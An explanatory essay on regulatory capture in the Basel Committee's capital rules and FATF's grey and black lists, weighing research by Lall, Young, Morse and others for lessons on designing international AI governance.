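# Lessons from the Basel Accords and FATF for capture risk in AI governance

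## What are the Basel Committee and FATF, and why compare AI governance with them?

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) are international bodies that write rules for finance. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, founded the Basel Committee in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt caused losses abroad. The committee writes the Basel Accords, which set how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The G7 governments founded FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and later extended its work to the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. FATF sets standards for national law and enforcement, reviews countries against them, and publicly names those with serious gaps.

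Neither the Basel Committee nor FATF is based on a treaty, and neither can pass laws. They produce soft law, meaning non-binding standards that states or regulators agree to put into their own law. Both sets of standards have still spread well beyond the countries that wrote them. More than 100 countries adopted the first Basel Accord, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to FATF's standards.

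That record attracts people who work on AI governance, the rules and institutions that steer how companies and governments build and use AI. A country that tightens the rules for its own AI developers may fear that developers elsewhere will pull ahead, much as a country that raises capital requirements may fear that its banks will lose business to foreign ones. A treaty could bind all the rivals, but treaties are slow to negotiate and can fail at home. In the foreword to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert chapters, Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton note that treaty commitments had better prospects at the end of the Second World War, when governments set up the International Civil Aviation Organization. Today, they write, overlapping formal and informal bodies share the work. They would rather ask which functions AI governance needs than which institution to copy.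 One function on Microsoft's list is setting common standards and getting countries to apply them consistently, and FATF is among its models for that.

Microsoft is also one of the companies that an international AI body would regulate, so anyone borrowing the design of the Basel Committee or FATF should also want to know who has controlled them. Microsoft's interest doesn't discredit the collection, whose historical chapter is by Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote *The Bankers' Blacklist*, a study of FATF.

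### How a Basel standard becomes national law

Basel standards are negotiated by officials from central banks and supervisory agencies, the authorities that license and inspect banks. For its first decades, the committee drew these officials from a small group of rich countries. It expanded in 2009 and 2014, reaching 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Members draft a standard, publish it as a consultative paper, and invite comments from anyone. They also run impact studies, in which banks calculate how the draft would affect their capital. After revisions, and sometimes further drafts, the members agree on a final text by consensus. Each member then has to turn it into domestic rules. In the European Union, this takes legislation. In the United States, the banking agencies can write most of the rules themselves, without a vote in Congress.

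The second accord, Basel II, shows how long this takes. According to *Reforming Global Banking Standards*, by the political scientist Ranjit Lall, the committee announced a review of the first accord in September 1998, published its first proposals in June 1999 and a much fuller draft in January 2001, and finished the new accord in 2004. The European Union adopted it in 2007. A small bank that first studied the proposals when the 2001 draft came out was therefore more than two years late, even though the formal comment period had only just opened. Lall's explanation of Basel II depends on that kind of timing.

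### Capital requirements and risk weights

Capital, in a bank, is funding that can absorb losses. Most of it is shareholders' equity. If borrowers default, the shareholders lose first, and depositors and other creditors still get their money as long as the capital lasts. A capital requirement is the minimum share of a bank's risk-weighted assets that such funding must cover, and a risk weight is the percentage of an asset's value that counts in the calculation:

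required capital = minimum ratio × risk weight × value of the asset

Basel I, the 1988 accord, set the minimum ratio at 8 percent and gave an ordinary corporate loan a weight of 100 percent. A bank that lent $100 million to a company therefore needed $8 million of capital (0.08 × 1.00 × $100 million) and could raise the other $92 million from depositors and lenders. At least half of the $8 million had to be Tier 1 capital, which is mainly equity. The rest could come from weaker forms, such as loan-loss provisions and subordinated debt (debt that the bank repays only after paying its other creditors). Government bonds had a weight of zero, so a bank could hold $100 million of them with no capital.

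Equity costs a bank more than debt does, so banks have a reason to fight for lower weights. If the weight on the same corporate loan fell to 50 percent, the bank would need $4 million of equity instead of $8 million, and could use the other $4 million to back a second loan of the same size. For a bank with $1 trillion of assets, a drop of five percentage points in the average weight frees $4 billion.

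Basel I's risk weights were also crude. As Lall describes, a loan to a secure blue-chip company counted the same as a retail customer's overdraft, so a bank could shift into riskier and better-paying lending without adding capital. Banks also bundled loans into securities and sold them while guaranteeing the buyers against some of the losses, which lowered the banks' capital requirement but left the risk with them. Capital in the banking system rose sharply in the early 1990s but was falling again by the end of the decade.

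Basel II was supposed to close these gaps with weights that followed risk more closely. Smaller banks would rely on grades from credit rating agencies. Large banks could calculate their capital requirements using internal ratings, which are their own models' estimates of credit risk. Supervisors had a reasonable argument for allowing this, since banks knew more about their borrowers than a table of weights could capture. But it also let the banks supply some of the numbers that determined how strictly they would be regulated, and most of the argument about regulatory capture at Basel concerns this decision.

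### How FATF evaluates and lists countries

The Basel Committee's standards apply to banks, while FATF's apply first to governments. FATF's 40 Recommendations set out what countries should criminalise, which businesses must check their customers' identities, and how countries should share information with foreign investigators. Assessors from other countries then carry out a mutual evaluation, which covers both a country's laws and how well they work in practice. All members are subject to evaluation, including the United States. FATF (2026) describes the US evaluation, which included a visit in March 2026 and was run jointly with FATF's regional bodies for Asia and the Pacific and for the Caribbean.

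A country that does badly usually gets about a year to fix the problems. If gaps remain, FATF's plenary, the meeting of its members each February, June and October, decides whether to put the country on one of two lists. FATF monitors countries on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", more closely and works with them, and each has committed to fix named deficiencies by agreed dates (FATF, 2026). The blacklist is for countries with more serious failings. *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (FATF, 2025) calls on FATF members to apply enhanced due diligence, meaning extra checks on customers and transactions, to every country on the blacklist, and to add countermeasures in the worst cases.

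FATF last changed its lists on 30 October 2026. It removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list, according to a notice to American banks from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, reproduced in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The blacklist still contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF calls for countermeasures against the first two, but only enhanced due diligence for Myanmar. The June grey list had 22 names (FATF, 2026), and FinCEN reported no additions in October, which leaves 18, including Vietnam, Nepal, Syria, Yemen, Venezuela, South Sudan, Papua New Guinea and the British Virgin Islands. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq joined only in June, at the same plenary that removed Algeria and Namibia, according to *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026) from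 New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs.

Monaco went from listing to removal in 28 months. FATF put it on the grey list in June 2024 and gave it an action plan (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). Two years later, its reforms had preliminary approval, but assessors still had to check them on site (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). Monaco was removed in October 2026. At its meeting that month, FATF warned Vietnam, which remains on the list, about its slow progress (The Star, *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes*, 2026).

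None of the countries on FATF's blacklist is a member, and neither is any of the ten grey-listed places named above. FATF has 38 member countries and territories, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and most of western Europe, though Russia has been suspended since February 2023. The European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council are also members. Nine regional bodies connect other countries to FATF, but belonging to one does not give a country a vote in FATF's plenary. Members can still be grey-listed, as Türkiye was in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, though FATF later removed both from the list.

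Each country's law determines what a FATF listing requires. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) sets out the British rules, under which banks and other regulated businesses must apply enhanced due diligence to any customer established in a blacklisted country. The regulations define those countries as the ones on FATF's published list, and the Treasury tells firms to consult that list directly. Legal duties in Britain therefore change when the plenary blacklists a country, without any further decision in London. Parliament and ministers still control this link. The automatic duty also covered grey-listed countries until 30 June 2026, when an amendment confined it to the blacklist. FinCEN's notice is milder, advising American institutions to consider FATF's position when they review their policies. The same soft law can therefore be close to binding in one country and advisory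 in another. Banks and investors may also pull back from a listed country when no law requires it, which is the mechanism Morse studies.

### Access, influence and capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry controls the rules or the regulator, so that the rules serve the industry at the public's expense. Lall takes a similar definition from the political scientists Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods, in which the regulated interests have "de facto control" and wealth passes to them from the rest of society. This definition is demanding because it requires both industry control and public loss. Lall uses "capture" and "excessive influence" fairly interchangeably, but distinguishing them from each other, and from mere access, makes much of the later disagreement easier to follow.

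Access is the chance to put a case to the people who decide. Evidence of it includes meeting records, seats on working groups and the circulation of drafts, and the dates matter as much as the names. Some of that evidence never becomes public. Lall reports that in the mid-1990s committee members and a lobby for large banks worked together under strict confidentiality rules. Access also doesn't guarantee success. Midwest Bank, a regional American lender, sent the committee its objections to the 2001 draft of Basel II, but large banks still got their internal ratings. The same caution applies to AI. Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, served in a personal capacity on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Her seat is evidence of access, but by itself it doesn't show what the body would have recommended without her.

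A group has influenced a rule if the rule would have been different without the group's actions. Researchers usually look for influence by comparing successive drafts with the submissions received between them. A match between what banks asked for and what they got is suggestive, but supervisors may have already wanted the same thing, or a finance ministry may have pushed for it. The evidence is much stronger when officials are on record opposing an idea, they change their minds after sustained contact with the industry, and no new technical finding or political instruction explains the change.

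To show capture, one has to show harm as well as influence, because banks know things about their own loans that supervisors do not, and their input can improve a rule. Judging harm requires a standard for what the rule was meant to achieve. The committee supplied one for Basel II in 1999, when it said that the new accord should at least maintain the overall level of capital in the system and should enhance competitive equality. An impact study can show whether a draft met those aims but not why it missed them, since supervisors who honestly overrated the banks' models could have arrived at the same figures as supervisors under the banks' control.

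Dominance by a powerful state is different from capture by companies. A government can shape an international standard to serve its national interest without any company's involvement. In practice the two are hard to separate, because governments often argue for what their own banks want. The distinction matters most for FATF, which lists countries rather than firms. If something is wrong with how FATF chooses its targets, the first place to look for the cause is the states that vote in its plenary.

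Research on the two bodies addresses three questions. Did large banks control the content of the Basel rules, or did regulators mainly give them a sympathetic hearing? How far did the most powerful states set the terms, at Basel and in FATF, for countries with little or no say? Does a FATF listing harm the listed country financially? The answer to the third question bears on the other two, because controlling the list would achieve little if being listed did no financial harm.

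## Did large banks or powerful states write the Basel rules?

The fullest argument that banks wrote the Basel rules comes from Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*. He starts from a theory by the political scientists Mattli and Woods, whose definition of capture he also borrows. They argue that whether a new rule serves the public or the industry depends on the setting in which officials write it and on demand for change from the people whom the current rules hurt. Capture is less likely in a setting with open meetings, due process, several points of access and outside oversight than in a closed, secretive forum. But they argue that even an open process ends in capture without that demand. For it to exist, these people must know how capture harms them, have allies who can supply expertise, money and an organisation, and share an idea of what better regulation would look like.

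Lall objects that this ignores when groups get involved. Rule-making takes years, and early choices become harder to undo as officials put work into them and banks spend money preparing to comply. He calls the benefit of getting involved early "first-mover advantage". It goes to groups that learn early what the committee is planning, usually through personal contacts. Lall distinguishes this advantage from wealth, noting that the five American banks with the most influence on Basel II together held only 36 percent of US deposits. That is still a lot of money, so the distinction is less clear than he suggests.

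In Lall's theory, arriving early at the negotiations matters only if the negotiators aren't effectively accountable to anyone at home. If informed legislators can refuse to ratify an agreement, arriving early helps little, because those who lose out can still get it rejected. Legislators usually have to endorse Basel agreements formally, but Lall thinks the rules are too technical for this to work as a check.

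### How internal ratings got into Basel II

In Lall's account, the early arrivals were the members of the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for the world's largest banks. Peter Cooke helped found it in 1983 while chairing the Basel Committee. William McDonough, who chaired the committee from 1998 to 2003, was a close friend of the IIF's managing director. The IIF set up a steering committee to advise on Basel II before negotiations on the accord began.

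In November 1997, the IIF began pressing for recognition of banks' own risk measurements, but regulators were doubtful. At the September 1998 conference where the committee announced its review of Basel I, Bank of England economists reported "significant hurdles" to using internal ratings, because the ratings were not transparent. Two Federal Reserve economists found that the rating systems of large American banks were less advanced than people had assumed. The committee's first paper, in 1999, discussed the idea in a few paragraphs. In February 2000, the IIF and the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body for derivatives dealers, published a report defending the banks' models. By the middle of that year, every committee member had accepted the idea, and the committee's working group on credit risk had begun informal work with the IIF. Lall's source for this is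 an interview with McDonough.

The January 2001 draft set out the internal-ratings approach in detail, and Lall says other banks found out about it then. An official of a lobby for American community banks told him that the approach was "already set in stone" by that point. The Reserve Bank of India warned that capital charges would rise significantly for banks in developing countries. The People's Bank of China wrote that the proposals mainly suited large, complex banks in the Group of Ten. Five developing countries protested at a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002. According to an observer from the International Monetary Fund, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". The rules on credit risk changed little between the 2001 draft and the final accord.

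Banks that used internal ratings stood to gain, according to two impact studies from 2006. In the first, US agencies estimated that minimum capital requirements would fall by an average of 15.5 percent at the large American banks using internal ratings. In the second, the committee estimated that requirements would fall by up to 26.7 percent for banks using internal ratings and rise by 1.7 percent for banks using the simpler standardised approach. These forecasts conflicted with the committee's own 1999 aims on capital and competition.

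The officials' change of mind is strong evidence of influence but weaker evidence of capture, because the February 2000 report may have persuaded them on its merits.

### What lobbyists won after the 2001 draft

The committee had also planned an explicit capital charge for the risks in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. ISDA objected that losses on such trades had been minimal, and the committee dropped the charge in September 2001. A former committee member later admitted to Lall that the committee had gone too far, adding that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

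Securitisation, the bundling of loans into securities, went the same way. Issuers divide these securities into slices, called tranches, and the 1999 draft gave the safest, with a credit rating of AAA, a risk weight of 20 percent. In 2001, the IIF and a European securitisation lobby complained that the weights were too high. The committee halved them for internal-ratings banks and then kept cutting, until the AAA weight reached 7 percent in 2004. For a bank holding $100 million of AAA tranches, the requirement at the 8 percent ratio changed as follows:

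1999 draft: 0.08 × 0.20 × $100 million = $1.6 million

2004 accord: 0.08 × 0.07 × $100 million = $0.56 million

A bank on the standardised approach still needed $1.6 million for the same securities. Rated securitised assets later produced some of the largest losses of the 2008 crisis.

Both cases fit Lall's theory less well than he suggests. The lobbies won these changes after the 2001 draft, when small banks were supposedly too late to matter. The securitisation lobby commented in the same year as Midwest Bank and got most of what it wanted. So timing can't be the whole explanation, and expertise or standing with the committee probably mattered too. Lall could reply that cutting a risk weight only changes a number, whereas dropping internal ratings would have meant scrapping years of work. That seems right to me, but it makes the theory about how disruptive each change would be rather than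 who came first.

### The case for state power

The first accord looks more like the work of governments. In the 1980s, American regulators wanted to protect their banks from growing Japanese competition. In January 1987, they and the Bank of England announced a common capital standard of their own. The prospect that they would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London pushed the rest of the committee towards the 1988 accord.

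The political scientist Duncan Wood extends this account to the committee's whole record. In *Governing Global Banking* (2005), he argues that the most important factor in its decisions has been America's ability to get agreements that suit itself and its banks. Lall objects that Basel II doesn't fit. It favoured large international banks wherever they were based, and members of Congress attacked American regulators for putting the country's regional banks at a disadvantage. Lall argues that a dominant state pursuing its national interest would hardly agree to such rules.

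The objection works against Wood's claim if the national interest includes the interests of every American bank. It is weaker if a government mainly backs its biggest banks, because the United States could then have got what it wanted from Basel II even though its small banks lost.

*Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) describes governments outside the committee adopting Basel standards over which they had no influence. Iran's central bank governor, for example, hoped that adopting the standards would reassure foreign lenders and help Iranian banks reconnect with them.

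### Did access become influence?

*Transnational regulatory capture?* (Young 2012), published in the same journal issue as Lall's article, reaches a different conclusion about the Basel II negotiations. Young used archives and interviews with participants to study the lobbying. He agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access to policymaking, but finds that access did not always bring influence and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. He therefore rejects the view that regulators are either completely captured or not captured at all.

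Even on internal ratings, the IIF won only part of what it asked for. It wanted the committee to recognise large banks' credit risk models. Under the final accord, banks estimate how likely a borrower is to default, how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that the bank would lose. But the committee's formula converts those estimates into a capital requirement.

Young's doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), examined lobbying campaigns aimed at the committee and at national regulators in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. He combined case histories, regression and a method for finding combinations of conditions associated with success. No single condition was enough to produce influence. Only one combination was, and it was fragile. Conflict between businesses strongly affected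 whether a campaign succeeded.

That last finding partly reconciles the two accounts. Small banks did oppose internal ratings, but only after the committee had committed to them, so the IIF faced little organised opposition from other banks during the crucial years.

The committee publishes no minutes, but better evidence on the regulators' side came from leaked accounts of the positions they took in private, which the trade publication Risk.net reported. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) combined those reports with speeches and official documents to cover 30 issues in Basel II and Basel III. It compared the positions of regulators from Britain, the United States, Germany, France and Japan with those of each country's banks. A regulator was 30 percent more likely to oppose a proposal if the country's largest banks opposed it. The effect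 was stronger where a proposal threatened the home banks while foreign banks were neutral. Smaller banks had no measurable effect, even where together they held more of the domestic market.

These results suggest that the influence of banks and states partly overlapped. Regulators fought for national interests at Basel, but they seem to have defined those interests as the interests of their countries' biggest banks. The link was strongest among regulators who had worked at large banks, which points towards capture. Haselmann and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate capture from other motives, such as a sincere belief that protecting the largest bank protects the economy. They also find that the committee weakened, delayed or dropped 11 of the 30 proposals. The other 19 got through without dilution, which suggests that the industry did not control the committee.

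### Lall's second test

Lall (2014), in *The Distributional Consequences of International Finance*, returned to the question with a more developed theory. He argues that financial rules are so technical that officials depend on a few experts from the largest firms. These experts join the officials' informal social networks, which gives them early access to the rule-making. Their proposals then survive because drafting takes substantial resources and voters cannot punish the drafters. He tested this theory by process tracing, which means checking whether events unfolded as each rival theory predicts. The method suits the problem because several theories predict that large banks will win and differ only on how.

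The Basel half of the study mostly reuses his earlier cases, so the new test is the half on global accounting standards. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes these standards. Large auditing firms from English-speaking countries wanted companies to record assets at current market prices, while many continental European companies preferred to record what they had paid. Eight of the board's 14 original members had worked for one of the six biggest auditing firms, and the firms also lent it staff. European banks objected after the board published a draft on financial instruments in June 2002, but even a complaint from the French president, Jacques Chirac, changed little in the board's text.

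This supports Lall's case against the view that wealth or state power decides everything, because the losers included major European banks and the government of a large economy. But the early arrivals won on all seven provisions he tabulates across the two bodies, so his study can't show how often early access fails, which is the question Young raised. It also isn't obvious that the public lost. One of the accounting changes made companies report the cost of paying staff in shares, which many investors would count as an improvement.

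### Basel III after Lall's verdict

Lall thought Basel III had failed in the same way as Basel II. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the political leaders of the G20 took charge of the agenda, and the committee published demanding proposals in December 2009. Then public attention faded, the committee took over the details again, and the banks lobbied over them. The IIF forecast that a 2 percent rise in capital requirements would cut output by 3.1 percent by 2015 in the eurozone, the United States and Japan. The committee and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, estimated the loss at 0.38 percent over five years. The committee still settled on a minimum of 4.5 percent for the strongest form of capital, up from 2 percent, plus a 2.5 percent buffer that banks can draw on under stress.

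He published this verdict in 2011, before most of the package had taken effect. Several provisions that he described as non-binding later became requirements:

| Provision | Lall's verdict | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio: capital as a share of assets, without risk weights | Non-binding until at least 2018; only 3 percent | Minimum standard of 3 percent from 2018 |
| Net stable funding ratio: reliable long-term funding for a bank's assets | Non-binding until at least 2018 | Minimum standard from 2018; in force in the United States from 2021 |
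| Surcharge for the largest global banks | Non-binding; 1.5 to 3 percent | Required in stages from 2016, generally at 1 to 2.5 percent |
| Internal ratings | Left in place | Restricted in 2017, with a floor under the results |

Lall was right about the delays and the modest numbers but wrong to treat the dilution as irreversible. In 2014 he still listed the surcharge as non-binding, although the committee had already decided to phase it in as a requirement. Commain (2022), in a doctoral dissertation on European lobbying, starts from the same mixed record, in which the banks won important concessions but Basel III also introduced demanding tools that they had strongly opposed.

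The change to internal ratings is the hardest for Lall's theory to absorb, because he had described them as entrenched since 2001. In December 2017, the committee barred banks from using some models and limited others. It also agreed an output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standardised approach would give:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (model result) and (0.725 × standardised result)

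Suppose the standardised approach gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own models give $50 billion. The floor raises the bank's figure to $72.5 billion, so its capital requirement at 8 percent rises from $4 billion to $5.8 billion. The bank can still use its models, but they can lower its requirement by at most 27.5 percent from the standardised level. AI regulators face a similar problem when they rely on developers' own evaluations.

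National interests help to explain why the committee adopted the floor. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, drew on nearly 600 internal documents from American regulators for *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025). It found that one of the regulators' two main aims was to bring the rules for foreign banks closer to those that American banks already faced. Internationally active American banks had to meet minimum ratios under both the standardised and the model-based calculations, so they had less to lose from a floor than European banks that relied heavily on models. In Germany, the Bundesbank's head of banking supervision called output floors "a reasonable approach" in October 2015. Thirteen months later he named avoiding one as a priority for the negotiations, but the committee still adopted a floor. Haselmann and colleagues connect his reversal to the position of Germany's largest bank.

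### The United States and the final rules

The United States helped negotiate the 2017 standards but was slow to apply them. Its banking agencies proposed rules for many of them in September 2023 and estimated that capital requirements would rise for most banks with at least $100 billion in assets. GAO reports that the agencies had not finished the rules by March 2025. In March 2026 they withdrew that plan and issued three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). That May, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the new version had no implementation deadline. It was also looser, and in *Looser Basel capital rules don't mean a windfall for bank shareholders*, Koyluoglu (2026) expected banks' capital burden to decline. The three proposals were still not final in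 late July.

The Federal Reserve has meanwhile changed its stress test, which is separate and estimates each large bank's losses in a severe recession to help set its capital requirement. In September 2026, the Fed's board voted 6–1 to average the results over two years and invite comments on the scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Anyone can comment on the test's design, but large banks have the most reason and the most staff to do so.

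The American delay complicates Lall's view that a meaningful domestic ratification stage would protect the public from deals that large banks had shaped early. At the domestic stage, US agencies proposed rules looser than the international standard. This is an imperfect test of his view, because agencies rather than legislators were making the decision, and a change of administration in 2025 had brought in leaders who favoured lighter rules. But it shows that large banks can lose at Basel and still get lower requirements at home.

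## Does FATF's blacklist work, and on whom?

Large banks usually lobbied for looser rules at Basel, but in Morse's account of FATF, banks in listed countries press their governments for stricter ones because a listing makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them. She calls the pressure that foreign banks and investors put on listed countries unofficial market enforcement. The "blacklist" in her book's title refers to both of FATF's lists, and most of the research is about the grey list.

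### From a listing to a new law

Regulators fine banks that fail to check their customers. In a talk about her book, Morse gives the example of Standard Chartered, fined $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. Banks therefore have to decide which customers are risky, and a customer's country is one of the easiest things to include in a risk model. FATF lists countries with weak controls. Foreign banks then check payments to and from a listed country more closely, which makes the payments slower and more expensive, and some banks stop doing business there. The country's own banks suffer and ask the government to do what FATF wants. Senior politicians may not have heard of FATF until the banks complain.

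Morse's strongest evidence concerns the last step in this chain, when countries change their laws. About 20 countries had a strong law against financing terrorism in 2009, and more than 100 had one by 2015. None of the countries that FATF later listed had such a law in 2009, compared with about a fifth of those it never listed. Five years after being listed, almost every listed country had passed one, while the equivalent figure for unlisted countries was about 25 percent. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower to pass one than many listed countries.

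That reversal is hard to explain without the list. But FATF also told listed countries which laws they had to pass to get off it, so the figures don't show that countries acted because they lost business. Morse finds that the countries for which cross-border banking mattered most acted fastest. Her theory predicts this, but we would expect the same pattern if governments merely feared losing business.

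Her Southeast Asian cases show the lobbying. In the Philippines, lending by foreign banks barely changed when FATF first grey-listed the country, but fell steeply as the listing continued and FATF threatened a harsher one. Remittances became more expensive to send, and the remittance industry pushed for reform. The Philippines passed a law against terrorist financing in June 2012. Thai industry groups also pushed for new laws, and FATF moved Thailand to a harsher category in February 2012. That April, Jorisch (2012) compared being on the list to being "labelled a financial pariah" in the Bangkok Post. Thailand passed its law in 2013.

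Turkey is a less clear example of market pressure. Its foreign bank lending also fell, but other governments in FATF had threatened to suspend its membership.

### Did foreign banks really pull back?

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, tested the first part of the chain. She used quarterly figures for 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, which are roughly what a country's banks owe to banks abroad. Her regression compared each country with itself over time and controlled for inflation, growth, debt and similar factors. The coefficient on listing was −0.157. Because the liabilities are in logarithms, this converts to a percentage as follows:

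change in liabilities = e^(−0.157) − 1 ≈ −14.5 percent

The political scientists Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance (2024) thought this estimate was suspiciously large, because the median country's liabilities fell by only about 10 percent over the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. They also noticed that the estimate was based on only 10 of the 47 listed countries. Many countries lacked figures for one or more of the controls, and the software dropped every incomplete observation, leaving 656 of 3,288.

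They first removed the controls but kept the same 656 observations, which hardly changed the result. When they then ran this simpler regression on every country with data on bank liabilities, most of the effect disappeared. The intervals in the first four rows are calculated from the standard errors.

| Test | Observations | Coefficient on listing | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's model | 656 | −0.157 | −0.245 to −0.069 |
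| Same observations, no controls | 656 | −0.148 | −0.238 to −0.058 |
| All available countries, no controls | 2,680 | −0.029 | −0.066 to 0.008 |
| Missing controls filled in by statistical estimates | 2,500 | 0.047 | −0.014 to 0.108 |
| Newer estimator, longer period | Quarterly data, 2000 to 2020 | −0.0996 | −0.434 to 0.235 |

The last row deals with a different problem. FATF lists countries at different times, so a standard model partly compares newly listed countries with ones listed earlier, whose lending may still be adjusting. The newer estimator takes each group of countries listed at the same time, compares it with countries that FATF never listed, and averages the results. Most of these groups are very small, which is why the interval is so wide. It runs from a fall of 35 percent to a rise of 26 percent, so this test can't rule out Morse's estimate any more than it can rule out zero.

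The regression on 2,680 observations is stronger evidence against Morse's estimate, since its interval includes no fall larger than about 6 percent. But it has no controls, and a country's lending may change for other reasons around the time of a listing. The regression in the fourth row has controls, and its interval also excludes Morse's figure. However, Case-Ruchala and Nance had to estimate many missing values for it and leave out ten listed countries with the worst gaps. Despite these weaknesses, the two regressions together suggest that 14 percent is too high as an average for all listed countries. A fall of a few percent is still possible, as is a large fall in the ten countries that Morse's model kept.

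Case-Ruchala and Nance also found no reliable effect on portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. They did not retest Morse's finding that listed countries change their laws.

### The list as a rational myth

To find out why banks might ignore the list, Case-Ruchala and Nance held seven interviews with compliance experts, including people at companies that research customers for banks. They found that FATF's list competes with many others, including those of the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and the Bank of England. A compliance officer in an earlier study had 35 pages of list titles, twelve to a page, or about 420 lists.

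Banks can also buy much better information than FATF's list, which covers only whole countries. One widely used database has profiles of more than 5 million people and companies. Employees of the research companies said their algorithms gave FATF's list little weight. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of 13 global banks, publishes a 107-question questionnaire for checking other banks. Nine of the questions mention FATF, but none is about its lists.

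Case-Ruchala and Nance conclude that the list is a "rational myth", a term from the sociology of organisations for a procedure that people believe in because it looks technical and rational, whatever its measured effect. FATF has a method almost 200 pages long and sends trained assessors, so governments assume that a listing must hurt. They change their laws to avoid the harm, which makes the list look powerful to everyone else. Governments similarly treat OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, as a cartel that controls oil prices, though research suggests it can't.

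This would explain how listing could change laws without much change in bank lending. But the interviews are weaker evidence than they look, because companies that sell data on individual customers have a commercial reason to call a country list crude. The competing lists also partly depend on FATF's. Since 2020, the European Commission has normally added countries to its own high-risk list once FATF lists them, and British law refers directly to FATF's blacklist. A bank that consults dozens of lists may therefore be counting FATF's judgement several times.

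### Larger estimates from the IMF and the Inter-American Development Bank

Two studies by economists at international lenders do find financial harm. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6 percent of GDP when FATF grey-lists a country, with an interval from 4.6 to 10.5 percent. The regressions covered 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the grey list, from 2000 to 2017. Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a machine-learning method, to select from 2,842 possible control variables those that best predicted either capital flows or listing.

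The 7.6 percent is a share of quarterly GDP and applies to a window from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after. That is still very large, since by Kida and Paetzold's comparison only a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a bigger quarterly drop during the global financial crisis. Listing periods made up only 0.7 percent of their data. They tried to correct for this by resampling, which gave estimates between 6.3 and 7.5 percent, but resampling doesn't add new listings. The estimate also grows from 4.8 to 8.2 percent as the window widens from one quarter on each side to four, and they acknowledge that the wider windows may include the effects of other causes.

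The newest estimate is much smaller. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) studied 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, and estimated that listing reduced banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. They also compared the quarters just before and after FATF published a listing and found an immediate drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. They attribute this to automated systems at many banks, which change a country's risk category only when FATF publishes its decision. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss.

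Some of this depends on the controls. Without them, Lagarda and Verastegui found no significant effect on banking inflows, much as Case-Ruchala and Nance found none on liabilities. Lagarda and Verastegui's effect became significant after they added controls such as US interest rates. That is odd because their model already had a separate term for each quarter, which should absorb anything that affects all countries at once. The comparison around the publication date is more persuasive because it relies less on choosing the right controls.

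The results conflict less than they seem to, because one study measures a stock of liabilities and the other a flow of new money. Suppose a country's banks owe foreign banks 30 percent of its annual GDP, and a listing cuts lending to them by 2 percent of quarterly GDP in each of four quarters:

lost lending over the year = 4 × 2 percent of quarterly GDP = 2 percent of annual GDP

fall in liabilities = 2 ÷ 30 ≈ 7 percent

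The newer estimator that Case-Ruchala and Nance used could easily miss a fall of 7 percent. Payment records also point to modest harm. Kida and Paetzold report that Collin, Cook and Soramaki found grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments, with no consistent change in the number they sent. Overall, the evidence suggests that grey-listing does some harm on average, mainly to money coming in, and probably less than either Morse or the IMF study estimated.

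### What banks do with risky customers

Even if banks do move money out of listed countries, they may still accept customers they should refuse. As a test, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed more than 7,400 requests to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. These firms set up shell companies, which exist only on paper and can hide who owns the money. FATF's standards require such firms to identify their customers.

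In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues analysed emailed requests to 1,639 firms that sell shell companies. Some emails mentioned international law or penalties, and others did not. A substantial number of firms were willing to break the rules, and firms in the rich countries of the OECD complied significantly less than those in developing countries. Mentioning FATF by name made no significant difference to compliance. Case-Ruchala and Nance cite these experiments as evidence about banks, but the firms were under less supervision than banks usually are.

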